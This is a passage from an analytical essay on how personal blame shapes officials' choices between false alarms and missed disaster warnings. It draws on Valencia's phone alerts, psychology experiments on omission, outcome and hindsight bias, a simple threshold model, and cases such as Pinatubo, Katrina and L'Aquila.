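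These totals exaggerate the change in officials' attitudes. The system was less than two years old when Valencia flooded, so its use would probably have grown anyway, and wildfires account for many of the later alerts. Comparing how the same government responds to the same kind of warning is more informative. Levante-EMV's *Un total de 20 Es-Alert desde el «tardío y erróneo» del 29-O* (2026) found that the Valencian government now usually sends an alert soon after Aemet issues a red warning. In September 2025 it sent one almost 13 hours before the warning was due to take effect, and in December it sent one 38 minutes after Aemet issued the warning.

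The government is not always so quick. In February 2026, it waited more than six hours after a red wind warning to send an alert. Cerrada (2026) reports in *Las víctimas de la DANA estallan por la "tardanza" del ES-Alert* that the government sent an alert that September at 10:08 p.m., after water had entered streets and ground floors and the airport had closed.

Rosa Álvarez, who leads an association of victims' families, thinks fear of blame explains the improvement. She said that officials had not learned more but that "nobody wants to do a Mazón", according to Europa Press' *Asociaciones víctimas dana ante ES-Alert en nuevas dana* (2026). She criticizes the government and cannot know its motives, but the timing fits her explanation. Urbano Fra Paleo, a disaster-risk expert, told El País that politicians had become more sensitive to the need for alerts, though he would not say they were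 overreacting.

Valencia had been sending no alerts, so an increase is not by itself evidence of an overcorrection. A phone alert is far less disruptive than evacuating a city, so it makes sense to send one at a much lower probability of danger. The main harm may come later, if people stop paying attention. Héctor Esteban, a telecommunications professor in Valencia, warns of a "cry wolf" effect and suggests keeping the loudest alerts for the most serious dangers and using lower-level messages for early warnings. Some of the flood's victims have similarly asked for a protocol that warns people in time without setting off their phones whenever it rains, according to Libertad Digital's *Víctimas de la DANA exigen medir las alertas para evitar la desconfianza* (2026).

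## What experiments show about judging officials

Valencia's government began sending alerts earlier after officials had watched Mazón lose his job and seen what a flood could do, and either or both could have influenced the change. Psychologists can separate such influences by describing an imaginary decision, keeping the odds fixed and changing a single detail, such as how the decision turned out. These experiments are less realistic, because most of the participants were students or online volunteers judging made-up stories, and nobody's career depended on their answers.

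### Harm from acting and harm from waiting

In 1976 American officials had to weigh deaths from a disease against injuries from a vaccine. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, gave 53 students a simplified version of that choice. A flu kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents it completely, but its side effects kill some children, and not necessarily the ones who would have died of flu. The students gave the highest vaccine death rate at which the government should still make vaccination compulsory. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 saves lives overall, so someone who only counted deaths would accept 9.

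Only 9 percent of the students gave an answer of 9 or 10, while 23 percent would accept no risk at all, and most of the rest chose something in between. But when the vaccine could kill only children who would have died of flu anyway, 47 percent accepted the maximum. In an example of omission bias, the students seem to have objected mainly to killing a child who would otherwise have lived, even if the vaccine saved more children than it killed.

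In a second experiment, with 24 usable participants, the average acceptable death rate from the vaccine was about 5.5, as if one vaccine death counted as much as almost two flu deaths. The rate was much the same whether students were deciding for their own child or for a whole state. The acceptable rate fell to about 4.5 when they learned that 1 percent of children were vulnerable to the vaccine and that no test could identify them, although the overall risk had not changed. Learning that some children were especially vulnerable to the flu made no significant difference. People seem to treat a known gap in the evidence as a reason not to act, even when nobody can fill it, and officials in an emergency nearly always face such gaps.

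Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether such research shows a general reluctance to vaccinate, and whether that reluctance would count as a bias. Ritov and Baron's data partly support these doubts. In one version, the vaccine killed nobody but sometimes failed to prevent the flu. The students should again have accepted a death rate of 9, but their average was only about 7, so at least half of the shortfall remained when vaccination could not cause a death. The scale also made mistakes look like reluctance, because a confused student had much more room to answer too low than too high. Neither problem explains why the answers changed when only the cause of death changed, so some omission bias probably remains, but it is smaller than the raw averages suggest.

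Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, found the bias in moral judgments too. In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the restaurant's salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it. Of 57 students, 37 judged silence less immoral than the recommendation. In a later version, the player was about to recommend the dressing when his opponent ordered it himself, so the player's intention was the same in both cases. Only 10 of the 33 students who agreed about the intention still judged the recommendation worse. Whether most people distinguish between acts and omissions therefore depends on how the question is put.

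*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples from 13 articles and found that, on average, people judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. The average effect was 0.45 (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77), measured as the gap between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen judgment of a harmful act will be harsher than a randomly chosen judgment of a harmful omission about 62 percent of the time. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results, so the true effect may be smaller.

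### When it is someone's job to act

The tennis player had no special duty to look after his opponent, whereas an emergency chief is paid to protect the public. If duty removes omission bias, the bias does little to reduce the blame she receives for staying silent.

Some evidence suggests that a decision-maker's role affects how people judge harmful acts and omissions. Ritov and Baron mention earlier work in which people showed the opposite bias when the decision-maker held a position of responsibility. In 1996 Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron reported that people distinguished less between harmful acts and omissions when the decision-maker's role made him responsible for the victim. Courts also take duty into account, as the Valencia judge did when she declined to investigate the mayors.

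One of Spranca and colleagues' experiments, however, found no sign that the bias toward inaction was weaker for officials. They asked 48 students to imagine being a doctor, a patient or a public health official. An infection had a 20 percent chance of causing brain damage, and a treatment that prevented the infection had a 15 percent chance of causing the same damage. In other cases, the two risks were swapped. Across all cases, students rated inaction above treatment by 11 points for the doctor, 14 for the patient and 23 for the official, on a scale from −100 to 100. The differences between the three roles were not statistically significant.

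The bias rarely changed which option students preferred. They favoured doing nothing over a safer treatment in only 19 of 144 comparisons. One student who did so explained that with treatment "the blame would be yours if brain damage occurred". The students were also rating their own options, and voters may expect more action from an official than from themselves.

In one of Baron and Hershey's experiments, ratings of a doctor suggest that outsiders do expect action. In the scenario, a woman has a 5 percent chance of having a curable cancer, and she and her doctor have agreed to treat it immediately only if the chance is at least 20 percent. An X-ray detects 80 percent of cancers but also gives a positive result for 20 percent of healthy people. Even a positive result would raise the chance of cancer only to about 17 percent, too low for treatment, so the X-ray isn't worth its cost and risk.

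Forty-one students rated the doctor on a scale from −30 to 30. Their average ratings were 11 to 17 for ordering the useless test and −9 to −1 for correctly skipping it. The students may not have worked out that the test was useless. But people who judge a real official won't usually do that arithmetic either, and an official who appears to have done nothing may look negligent even when no action would have helped.

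### The same decision after good and bad luck

Baron and Hershey designed their experiments to detect outcome bias. In the first, 20 students read about a man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but 8 percent of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision at 0.85 when the operation succeeded and at −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions.

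The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes should affect ratings of decisions. Seven said they should not, but those seven had still rated successful decisions higher. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, and all four had shown the same bias. So asking people to ignore the outcome may not help much, because they can sincerely believe they already have.

Twenty students is a very small sample, but the finding has held up well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-operation story with 692 people online, after publishing their analysis plan. Each participant saw only one outcome, as the public does. Either the patient or his doctor chose the operation, and the effect was 0.77 standard deviations for one and 1.1 for the other. With effects of that size, a random rating after success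 will be higher than a random rating after failure between 71 and 78 percent of the time. Among participants who said outcomes should not count, the effect was still 0.64, though the confidence interval was wide.

A failed operation is harm caused by acting, so the doctor who skipped the useless X-ray is a closer comparison for a missed warning. Students rated that decision about 8 points lower on the 60-point scale if the woman turned out to have cancer, but the difference shrank to half a point when Baron and Hershey used the same story with 29 other students. Outcome bias is well established for actions that go wrong, but this evidence for it after reasonable inaction is much weaker.

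### Dangers that look obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias distorts people's estimates of how likely an outcome was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in 1975 with short historical episodes that could have ended in several ways. He told some participants how an episode had ended and asked them what probability people who did not know the ending would give it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities those people actually gave.

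Attempts to repeat this experiment have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the research organisation FORRT's online record of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful attempt, in 2021, Chen and colleagues tested 890 people and found an effect of 0.60. The failures date from 2024 and 2025, and the 2025 team concluded that the original experiment had low replicability. However, a study can also fail to find a significant difference because it is too small to detect one. Another FORRT entry, *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, lists a second success for Chen's team, which repeated a related experiment with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40. Hindsight bias is probably real, but these results support less confidence in its size than Aiyer and colleagues' results do for outcome bias.

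In the experiment closest to the flood example, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people in 1995 to judge a city's flood precautions. Some participants decided in advance whether the city should do more, and about three-quarters concluded that a flood was too unlikely to justify it. Others acted as jurors after a flood had damaged someone's property, and most of them found the city negligent for not doing more. The jurors also gave higher estimates of how likely the flood had been, and an instruction meant to correct for hindsight made no significant difference.

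Some increase in the jurors' estimates would have been reasonable, since a flood is evidence of how likely floods are. Fischhoff avoided this problem by asking what people who didn't know the outcome would say. Kamin and Rachlinski's result is still troubling for officials, because a court judging negligence is supposed to consider what the city could have known at the time.

Hindsight can also make a danger look smaller. *A policy maker's dilemma* (McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther, 2011) cites a study of Americans' fears of terrorism. After a year without incident, people remembered their earlier estimates of the risk as lower than they had been. An official who raises a false alarm may face the same problem. After an evacuation for a flood that didn't come, people may remember a 2 percent chance of flooding as zero.

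### Blame for terrorist attacks

In their own experiments, McGraw and colleagues studied the blame that governments face for failing to prevent attacks. They began by asking 60 students how the US Department of Homeland Security should set its budget. Fifty-five percent said it should balance how likely each attack was against its consequences. Only 1 percent thought it should concentrate on the attacks that the public would blame it for most, and nobody chose the attacks that people would find most upsetting. So in principle, most of the students wanted the government to follow something like the p > C/L rule.

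In the first main study, 111 Princeton students said how much they would blame the government for failing to stop attacks on six well-known buildings, bridges and stations with a hijacked plane, a truck bomb or a rocket launcher. At the end of an hour of unrelated questionnaires, they estimated how likely terrorists were to attempt each kind of attack.

| Means of attack | Average blame (0 to 6) | Average likelihood (0 to 10) |
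|---|---|---|
| Hijacked plane | 3.50 | 3.69 |
| Truck bomb | 2.90 | 4.70 |
| Rocket launcher | 3.04 | 3.35 |

The students thought a truck bomb was the most likely attack but blamed the government most for a hijacked plane. Across individuals, the correlations between blame and likelihood were between 0.06 and 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Half the students were told that each attack would kill 300 people and the other half that it would kill 50, but this difference had no effect on blame.

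McGraw and colleagues surveyed members of the Decision Analysis Society, who weigh consequences by their probability for a living. Of the 323 who took part, 293 finished. One group rated blame for 14 kinds of attack, and another rated likelihood. Everyone then rated how much budget priority each attack deserved. The average correlation with priority was 0.63 for blame and 0.23 for likelihood. When the researchers averaged the answers for each attack, blame alone explained 64 percent of the variation in priorities, and likelihood alone explained 5 percent. Together they explained 80 percent, so likelihood did matter once the analysis took blame into account. McGraw and colleagues somewhat understate this when they summarize perceived likelihood as a poor predictor of the priorities.

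In a third study, 115 adults judged 12 attacks, from a cyberattack to a nuclear explosion. Across the attacks, blame was strongly correlated with how severe people thought the attack was and how upsetting they found it (0.91 for each). Its correlation with likelihood was −0.38, which was not significant with so few attacks. In this study, blame was also closely related to the number of casualties, perhaps because each participant saw all the attacks and could compare them. The public usually judges one disaster at a time, as did the students in the first study, who assigned the same blame for 50 deaths as for 300.

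The last study tested whether telling people the odds, as any official could, would change their judgments. Half of 180 adults saw a ranking of the 12 attacks by likelihood, said to come from risk experts. People setting budgets appeared to use the ranking, as the strength of the correlation between likelihood and priority rose from 0.03 to 0.67. But people assigning blame after an attack ignored it, and the correlation stayed at almost zero. An official could therefore persuade the public in advance that a danger is too unlikely to spend much on, and still get full blame if it happens. The contrast between budgets and blame is statistically weak, however, because each group had only about 18 people and the result just missed the usual 5 percent level when the researchers analysed individuals' answers.

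It isn't obvious that blame should follow likelihood. Airports spend heavily on security, which may be why a hijacking seems less likely than a truck bomb. If hijackers succeed anyway, people can reasonably suspect that somebody made a serious mistake. McGraw and colleagues tested whether people blamed the government more for attacks that seemed easier to prevent, and found little connection. This was a weak test, because participants thought nearly all the attacks were about equally hard to stop. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not survey policymakers or examine real decisions.

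### Comparing the two errors

Omission bias leads people to blame an official less if she stays silent and more if her alarm hurts people, as the 1976 vaccine and the Rita evacuation did. Outcome and hindsight bias increase the blame for either error. Comparing effect sizes can't show the net effect of the three biases, because the experiments measured different judgments about different stories. McGraw and colleagues' results suggest that severity would usually make people blame officials more for missed warnings, since a flood that kills 200 people is far more upsetting than a needless evacuation. But the researchers asked only about failures to prevent an attack, not about blame for closing an airport over a threat that came to nothing.

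Baron and Hershey's third experiment allows an indirect comparison. Forty students judged a man's choices between prizes, knowing what the rejected option would have paid. In one case he could take $100 for certain or a 50 percent chance of $200. Taking the certain sum is like raising an alarm, because he gives up some money to avoid the risk of losing more. The two options are worth the same on average, so neither choice is a mistake. The same is true for an official exactly at the social threshold.

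| What the man did | Equivalent in an emergency | Average rating (−30 to 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Took $100 when the gamble would have lost | Justified alarm | 18.1 |
| Took $100 when the gamble would have won | False alarm | 12.4 |
| Gambled and won | Justified silence | 3.0 |
| Gambled and lost | Missed warning | −8.9 |

Bad luck lowered the man's rating by about 6 points if he had played safe and about 12 if he had gambled. Across all the choices in the experiment, the average drops were 5 and 10 points. If people judged officials in the same way, they would punish a missed warning about twice as heavily as a false alarm, even when both decisions were equally sound. The students also preferred the safe choice whatever happened, though that may be an ordinary dislike of risk. The comparison with officials leaves out a lot, because the man was playing for his own prize and nobody got hurt.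 He also had to post a reply either way, so omission bias could hardly affect the ratings.

Omission bias might narrow the gap. In one scenario in Ritov and Baron (1995), *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, a decision-maker could change a production process or leave it alone. Participants judged changing it more favorably than leaving it alone, but this reversed when the decision-maker learned that the rejected option would have turned out even better. After a false alarm, everyone knows that silence would have done no harm, so people may be least forgiving of an official for having acted then.

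None of these experiments compared how people judge the same official, facing the same odds, after a false alarm and after a missed warning. A direct test would give four groups the story of the river and the town, one group for each of the four outcomes, and would state the chance of a flood and the losses from each error. The difference in blame between the two errors would show how much the public contributes to the blame ratio, which is the personal harm to an official from a missed warning divided by the harm from a false alarm. Some versions should also include a history of earlier alarms, because people may forgive a first false alarm much more readily than a fifth. The results would still be questionnaire ratings, and only evidence from real careers and court cases could show how often officials lose their jobs because of such blame.

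## How personal blame moves the alarm threshold

Experiments suggest how harshly people might judge each error, but not how an official would respond to that judgment. Extending the arithmetic in the flood example gives an idea of her response. Let F be the personal harm to the official from a false alarm, such as ridicule, lost credibility or a lost job, and let M be the personal harm from a missed warning. Suppose for now that she cares only about these harms, and that nobody blames her when she gets it right.

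If she evacuates the town, she pays F whenever the river doesn't flood, so her expected blame is (1 − p) × F. If she waits, her expected blame is p × M. Evacuating is safer for her when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

p > F/(F + M).

This is her personal threshold, which can also be written as 1/(1 + M/F), where M/F is the blame ratio. Doubling both penalties doesn't change the ratio, so her decision stays the same.

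### What the blame ratio would have to be

In the flood example, the social threshold C/L is 1 percent. The personal threshold matches it only if

M/F = L/C − 1,

which is 99. The "minus 1" is there because preventing a disaster also costs money. A false alarm wastes C, or 10 million. A missed warning loses 1,000 million, but avoiding that loss would have cost 10 million, so the official's error cost society 990 million. If people blamed her in proportion to the avoidable loss, the ratio would be 990 to 10, and she would do what was best for the public without caring about it at all.

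| Blame ratio M/F | Personal threshold | At a 10 percent chance of flooding | At a 0.5 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | Waits | Waits |
| 4 | 20 percent | Waits | Waits |
| 99 | 1 percent | Evacuates | Waits |
| 999 | 0.1 percent | Evacuates | Evacuates |

Only the official with a ratio of 99 makes the right decision on both nights. An official whom people punish four times as hard for a missed warning as for a false alarm waits until the chance of a flood reaches 20 percent, even though her incentive to act early seems strong. Doubling the penalty for a missed warning would lower her threshold only to 11 percent. If the ratio were about 2, as the ratings of Baron and Hershey's gambler suggested, she would wait until 33 percent.

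There may also be a limit to how harsh the punishment for missed warnings can be. Punongbayan could have lost his job over a false alarm at Pinatubo, and it is hard to think of a lawful penalty 99 times worse than that. For an official in his position, reducing F would lower the threshold far more than increasing M.

Waiting too long and acting too early don't cost society the same amount. At a 10 percent chance, the official with a ratio of 4 saves 10 million by waiting but loses 100 million on average. At a 0.5 percent chance, the official with a ratio of 999 spends 10 million to avoid an average loss of 5 million. But nights with a 0.5 percent chance may be much more common than nights with a 10 percent chance, so the overcautious official could cost society more over a career.

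The formula can also be used to calculate an official's blame ratio from the risk at which he would act. Mathews, the health secretary in 1976, thought a politician could not defend doing nothing at a 2 percent risk. If blame had been his only motive, his blame ratio would have been at least 49. Zamberletti said in 1985 that he would rather give ten false alarms than witness more catastrophes. If he literally meant ten false alarms for one catastrophe, his threshold was about 9 percent, well above the 2 percent chance of a strong earthquake that Grandori and Guagenti later estimated for such shocks. The number ten was surely rhetoric, but even someone who sounds very tolerant of false alarms may have a threshold too high for a rare danger.

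### Disasters that happen despite a warning

Warnings rarely save everyone, and the public may blame an official for deaths even when she gave the right warning. Call that blame B. Evacuating now costs her B if the flood comes and F if it doesn't, and her threshold becomes

p > F/(F + M − B).

Suppose M is 99 times F. If B is zero, she acts when the chance of a flood reaches 1 percent, as before. If B is 90 times F, she waits until it reaches 10 percent. If B equals M, she gains nothing by warning anyone, so she never does, however likely the flood is.

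Blame for a disaster therefore affects her decision only to the extent that warning people would reduce it. Public anger that adds the same amount to M and B has no effect. A town that sacks whoever is in charge when the river floods, whether or not they gave a warning, gives its officials no reason to issue one, though it may think it is being strict about missed warnings. Credit for a justified alarm makes B negative, which lowers the threshold.

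### Repeated alarms, short terms and shared decisions

The formula treats every false alarm as if it were the official's first. Suppose instead that the second brings her twice as much blame as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, while M, the blame for a missed warning, stays at 99 times the blame for the first false alarm. She will order her first evacuation when the probability of disaster reaches 1 percent, but after nine false alarms she will wait until it reaches about 9 percent. This would happen even to a very good official, since nearly all justified alarms about a rare danger turn out to be false. If she looks ahead, she will be reluctant to raise even the first alarm, because a false alarm increases the blame for every later one.

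Quiet years can have a similar effect without any blame. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, show that people who know little about a risk become complacent faster than experts do. Suppose an expert puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 2 percent because 20 occurred in 1,000 years. She tells an official the figure, but he gives it only as much weight as if it came from a record of one disaster in 50 years. After 50 more years without a disaster, her estimate has barely fallen, to 1.9 percent, while his has halved to 1 percent. Both have updated correctly given what each believed. An observer who sees only the official's behaviour could easily mistake his complacency for fear of a false alarm.

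Many precautions, such as higher levees, protect people for decades, but the official who pays for them may serve only four years. Let q be the share of the risk that falls within her term. If the disaster comes later, voters will see an expensive precaution that seems unnecessary while she is in office, and someone else will be blamed for the damage. She therefore acts only when p × q exceeds F/(F + M). With a blame ratio of 99 and a fifth of the risk in her term, her threshold rises from 1 to 5 percent. Inquiries that trace a failure back to earlier officials would lower the threshold again.

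Benoît and Dubra apply this reasoning to the levees of New Orleans. Based on the historical record, the chance of a Category 5 hurricane was 2.4 percent over four years and 4.7 percent over eight, so politicians who neglected the levees could expect to get away with it, even though neglect was a terrible bet for the city. Bonfiglioli and Gancia, in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, reach a related conclusion about costly policies in general. In their model, voters can't observe policies directly, so incumbents spend too little on the future to look competent now. Surprisingly, more uncertainty reduces the problem, presumably because voters then learn less from current results and politicians gain less by improving them.

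Sharing a decision can also raise the threshold, depending on how people share the blame. Suppose five officials would split the blame for a missed warning equally, but whoever raised a false alarm would bear all of F. With M at 99 times F, each official's threshold rises from 1 to 4.8 percent. If they would also split the blame for a false alarm equally, the ratio stays at 99 and the threshold stays at 1 percent. An official who wants to evacuate therefore has a reason to get her colleagues to sign the order.

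Each official may also hope that another will act. Game theorists call this the Volunteer's Dilemma. Suppose that a person who acts loses 1 unit, and that each person loses 10 if nobody acts, however large the group. A person alone will always act. With two people, in the stable outcome where both behave alike, each stays silent 10 percent of the time, so both stay silent 1 percent of the time. With five, each stays silent 56 percent of the time, and all five stay silent 5.6 percent of the time.

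Adding people can make accidents less likely, because each may notice something the others miss. In one of Benoît and Dubra's worked examples, accidents are least likely with five people. They also cite a simulated-cockpit experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which two-person crews were essentially no better than one person at detecting problems. Tests of whether groups diffuse responsibility have had mixed results. The failure to evacuate Armero fits the theory, though poor communications and confusion about the danger could also explain it.

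### How voters might set the penalties

The formula takes F and M as given. In several formal models, F and M instead depend on what people infer about a politician from what happens, and even perfectly rational voters can end up with too little protection.

Fox and Van Weelden (2015), in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, consider a policymaker who wants to keep his job. Voters, or whoever employs him, can't see how able he is or whether he has prepared for a crisis, so they judge his ability only by how things turn out, then decide whether to keep him. They would want him to prepare for a crisis that could be catastrophic, but if it is rare enough, he works instead on things that make life better when no crisis occurs.

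Suppose the chance of a crisis during an elected official's term is 1 percent. Time spent checking flood defences will help his reputation in one term out of a hundred, while the same time spent on schools will help it in the other 99. Voters can do no more than remove him after a flood, and they can also do that after a term of bad schools. The model fits unseen work, such as testing how a warning will reach a town at night, better than an evacuation, which everyone can see.

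In Benoît and Dubra's model, voters do see what the official announces. He privately learns whether the risk of a disaster is high or low, and his information is reliable only if he is competent. Voters see whether the disaster happens during his term, and vote him out if their confidence in his competence has fallen at all. Suppose the disaster can happen at most once in a term, and even the "high" risk is below 50 percent. Then the term will probably pass without a disaster, which slightly lowers voters' confidence in an official who announced a high risk. If voters take him at his word, he behaves as if the risk is low, whatever he knows and however terrible the disaster would be. If they realize this, they learn nothing from his announcements.

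The 50 percent matches the first row of the table because an official who loses office for either error has a blame ratio of 1. This result comes from the model's harsh assumption that the slightest loss of confidence costs him the election. Longer terms would help by giving voters more evidence about the true risk, but for a rare danger the terms would have to be very long. Voters could also promise to re-elect him regardless, which would remove his reason to hide what he knew, but also any reason to make an effort to learn it.

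Gailmard and Patty's model in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) centres on distrust, because voters don't know politicians' motives. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024) give the example of a seawall in *Climate Games*. It may be the best way to keep out the sea, or it may be a way to give work to the mayor's friend, who owns the construction company. Money for rebuilding flooded houses is easier to check, since anyone can see that they need rebuilding. In Gailmard and Patty's equilibrium, voters are certain that politicians spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish anyone who spent more.

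This adds a penalty missing from the simple formula, because people suspect the politician as soon as she spends the money, whether or not the disaster comes. If that penalty is S, her threshold is (F + S)/(F + M). If M is 99F and S is 4F, the penalty raises her threshold from 1 to 5 percent.

### Whether voters really punish prevention

American election results fit the theory reasonably well. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) studied presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Incumbents won more votes in counties that had received more disaster relief, but spending on prevention made no difference to their vote. The paper estimated that each dollar spent on prevention saved about $15 in later damage. Gailmard and Patty built their model partly to explain such patterns. But the results would look the same if voters liked prevention and never heard about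 it.

Andrews, Delton and Kline (2023), in *Who Do You Trust?*, tested the distrust directly with a game. Four citizens could each give part of their money to build a levee, and would lose the rest if they didn't give enough between them. Only a fifth player, the leader, knew what the levee cost, and could lie about it. In one version the leader kept a quarter of any money left over, so the leader always profited most by claiming the highest possible price. Citizens trusted the leader less and gave less in that version. But the experimenters had told them the rules, and voters seldom know so exactly how a mayor might profit from a seawall.

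The best evidence against the theory comes from a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, reported in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024). In the survey, 69 percent said the government should prioritise prevention and 20 percent said relief. Most people with little trust in government also chose prevention, and respondents did not find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief. They also favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention, whereas the voters in Gailmard and Patty's theory would have punished them. Respondents gave up nothing by favouring prevention in a survey, but the researchers also found that real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures.

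These results suggest that prevention wins few votes mainly because voters don't see it, which is closer to Fox and Van Weelden's model than to Gailmard and Patty's. Politicians may also misjudge the voters. *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, found that the American public was equally interested in preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues add that the state legislators in that research wrongly thought their constituents cared more about relief. An official acts on the F and M she expects, so a mistaken fear of voters can raise her threshold as much as a justified one.

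Voters can be fair and still vote out an incumbent after a disaster. In *Learning about Voter Rationality*, Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg argue that a disaster gives voters a chance to learn about the incumbent, and that rational voters may change their minds without blaming her for the weather. During a flood, for example, voters can see how well the pumps and the emergency service work, which they can't see in a dry year. Part of M may therefore be a sensible response to new evidence.

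### Conscience and partial measures

All of this assumes an official who would let a town drown to avoid embarrassment. Real officials usually care about the public as well, and a little concern goes a long way. Suppose she dislikes the blame for a false alarm as much as she would dislike the public losing 100 million, and the blame for a missed warning four times as much. Adding the public's costs to her own gives a threshold of

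(10 + 100)/(1,000 + 400 + 100) ≈ 7 percent,

instead of 20 percent. That is still a rather selfish official, since she would waste almost 100 million of other people's money to avoid a false alarm. If the figure is 10 million, her threshold falls to about 2 percent. Conscience has this effect because the loss from a flood is so much larger than everything else in the calculation. It may help to explain why Punongbayan kept raising the alert despite the risk to his job.

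Most officials also have more than two options. They can put buses on standby, open shelters, or tell people in the lowest streets to sleep elsewhere. If such a step costs 1 million and prevents 40 percent of the flood damage, it is worth taking at any probability above 0.25 percent. It is also less embarrassing than an evacuation if the river stays low, so an official who fears blame may be willing to take it early.

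But some partial measures protect only the official. A vague warning at the bottom of a weather bulletin saves hardly anyone, but she risks almost nothing by issuing it and can later tell an inquiry that she warned people. If it reduces the blame she expects after a flood, she has a reason to issue it even when a flood is very unlikely. Out of fear of blame, the same office could then issue too many weak warnings and order too few evacuations, and no one could tell from the number of alarms alone whether it was acting too early or too late.

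## Whether blame favours inaction on unprecedented dangers

In theory, fear of blame can make an official act too late or too early, and the historical cases include both errors.

| Case | What people knew | What officials did | What happened | Who paid for it | The next decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US swine flu, 1976 | One death; experts privately put a pandemic at 2–20 percent | Vaccinated over 40 million people | No pandemic; about 450 extra cases of paralysis | The CDC's director lost his post, partly over swine flu | No clear link to a later decision |
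| La Soufrière, 1976 | Thousands of earthquakes; later estimate of a 30 percent chance of eruption | Evacuated 73,000 people | Steam explosions only | Tazieff, who had denied the danger | No clear link to a later decision |
| Garfagnana, 1985 | About a 2 percent chance of a strong earthquake | Raised the alarm on television | One very slight shock | Officials faced a magistrate's inquiry | Reassurance at L'Aquila |
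| Armero, 1985 | A map showed mud covering the town | Left people in place | About 22,000 deaths | Too many people shared responsibility to single one out | A mistaken evacuation call three days later |
| Pinatubo, 1991 | Signs of rising magma; past eruptions all large | Moved over 60,000 people | Huge eruption; 200 to 400 deaths | Nobody | A high alert for months in 1992 |
| Katrina, 2005 | A hurricane was approaching New Orleans | Ordered evacuation late | At least 986 deaths | The federal relief chief resigned, mainly over slow relief | Early evacuation before Rita |
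| Rita, 2005 | A Category 5 storm seemed to be heading for Houston | Urged the coast to leave | The storm missed Houston; dozens died in the evacuation | No leading official | No general evacuation before Harvey |
| Influenza, 2009 | A new virus was spreading worldwide | Declared a pandemic | Mild for most people; about 284,500 deaths | WHO faced a year of accusations | A slow declaration on Ebola |
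| L'Aquila, 2009 | About a 2 percent chance of a strong earthquake | Reassured residents | Over 300 deaths | A court convicted seven men; appeal judges cleared six | Night-time alarm in the Garfagnana |
| Valencia, 2024 | A red weather warning from early morning | Sent the phone alert in the evening | 233 deaths in the province | The regional president and a minister lost office | Faster and more frequent alerts |

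After seven of these ten episodes, the next officials leaned towards the opposite error. This is limited evidence that the earlier episodes influenced later decisions, because about half of all decisions would differ from the one before even if officials chose between alarm and silence by tossing a coin. The dangers also differed. The link is clearest for Harvey, because Houston's mayor cited Rita when he explained his decision. It is weakest for Ebola, where leaked messages gave other reasons for the delay.

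Memory explains the reversals better than punishment does. Texas evacuated early before Hurricane Rita, although nobody had lost office over the late evacuation of New Orleans before Katrina. The punishment theory fits Guadeloupe worst, because the scientist who lost his job there had correctly said that no eruption was coming.

These cases also do not suggest that blame generally favours silence. The heaviest penalties, prison sentences and the loss of high office, followed disasters in Italy and Spain. But these are famous cases, and officials who correctly decide to wait rarely attract attention. All ten dangers were also of a familiar kind. The swine flu experts remembered 1918, Mount Pelée had destroyed a town near Guadeloupe, and mud had buried the site of Armero before. People may respond quite differently to a danger that nobody has experienced.

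### The tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, has made the fullest case that societies neglect such dangers. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, starts from the better-known tragedy of the commons, in which each person has a reason to overuse a shared resource such as a fishery. People can see the fish disappearing and can learn from experience to cooperate. A rare catastrophe may give them no such chance to learn. He calls the mismanagement of these risks the tragedy of the uncommons, and he gives three causes:

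- **Unavailability:** people judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and an unprecedented danger has none.
- **Mass numbing:** people's concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. McGraw and colleagues' students, who assigned the same blame for 50 deaths as for 300, fit this description.
- **Underdeterrence:** the threat of punishment is too weak to make people prevent the harm.

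Underdeterrence is the cause most closely tied to blame. An official can lose her career only once, however large the loss to society. Suppose a missed warning can never harm her more than 100 times as much as a false alarm. If she cares only about blame, she will never act on a probability below about 1 percent. That threshold suits the town in the flood example. But if the loss were a thousand times larger and protection cost the same, the best threshold for society would be 0.001 percent.

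Concern for the public narrows this gap but does not close it. An official might dislike the blame for a false alarm as much as she would dislike the public losing 100 million. She would then act against the larger loss only once its probability reached about 0.011 percent, which is still eleven times the social threshold. Making the penalty for a missed warning ten times harsher would barely lower that figure, because the penalty is tiny compared with the loss she already cares about. Reducing the blame for false alarms would lower it much more.

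A large enough disaster also leaves no one to assign blame. LawAI, in a commentary on harm from AI systems, notes that a court could not enforce damages if the award bankrupted the company or the disaster destroyed the legal system. Voters and inquiries could not hold an official to account after such a disaster either. The official would presumably fear for her own life, but one life is also a small stake compared with everyone else's.

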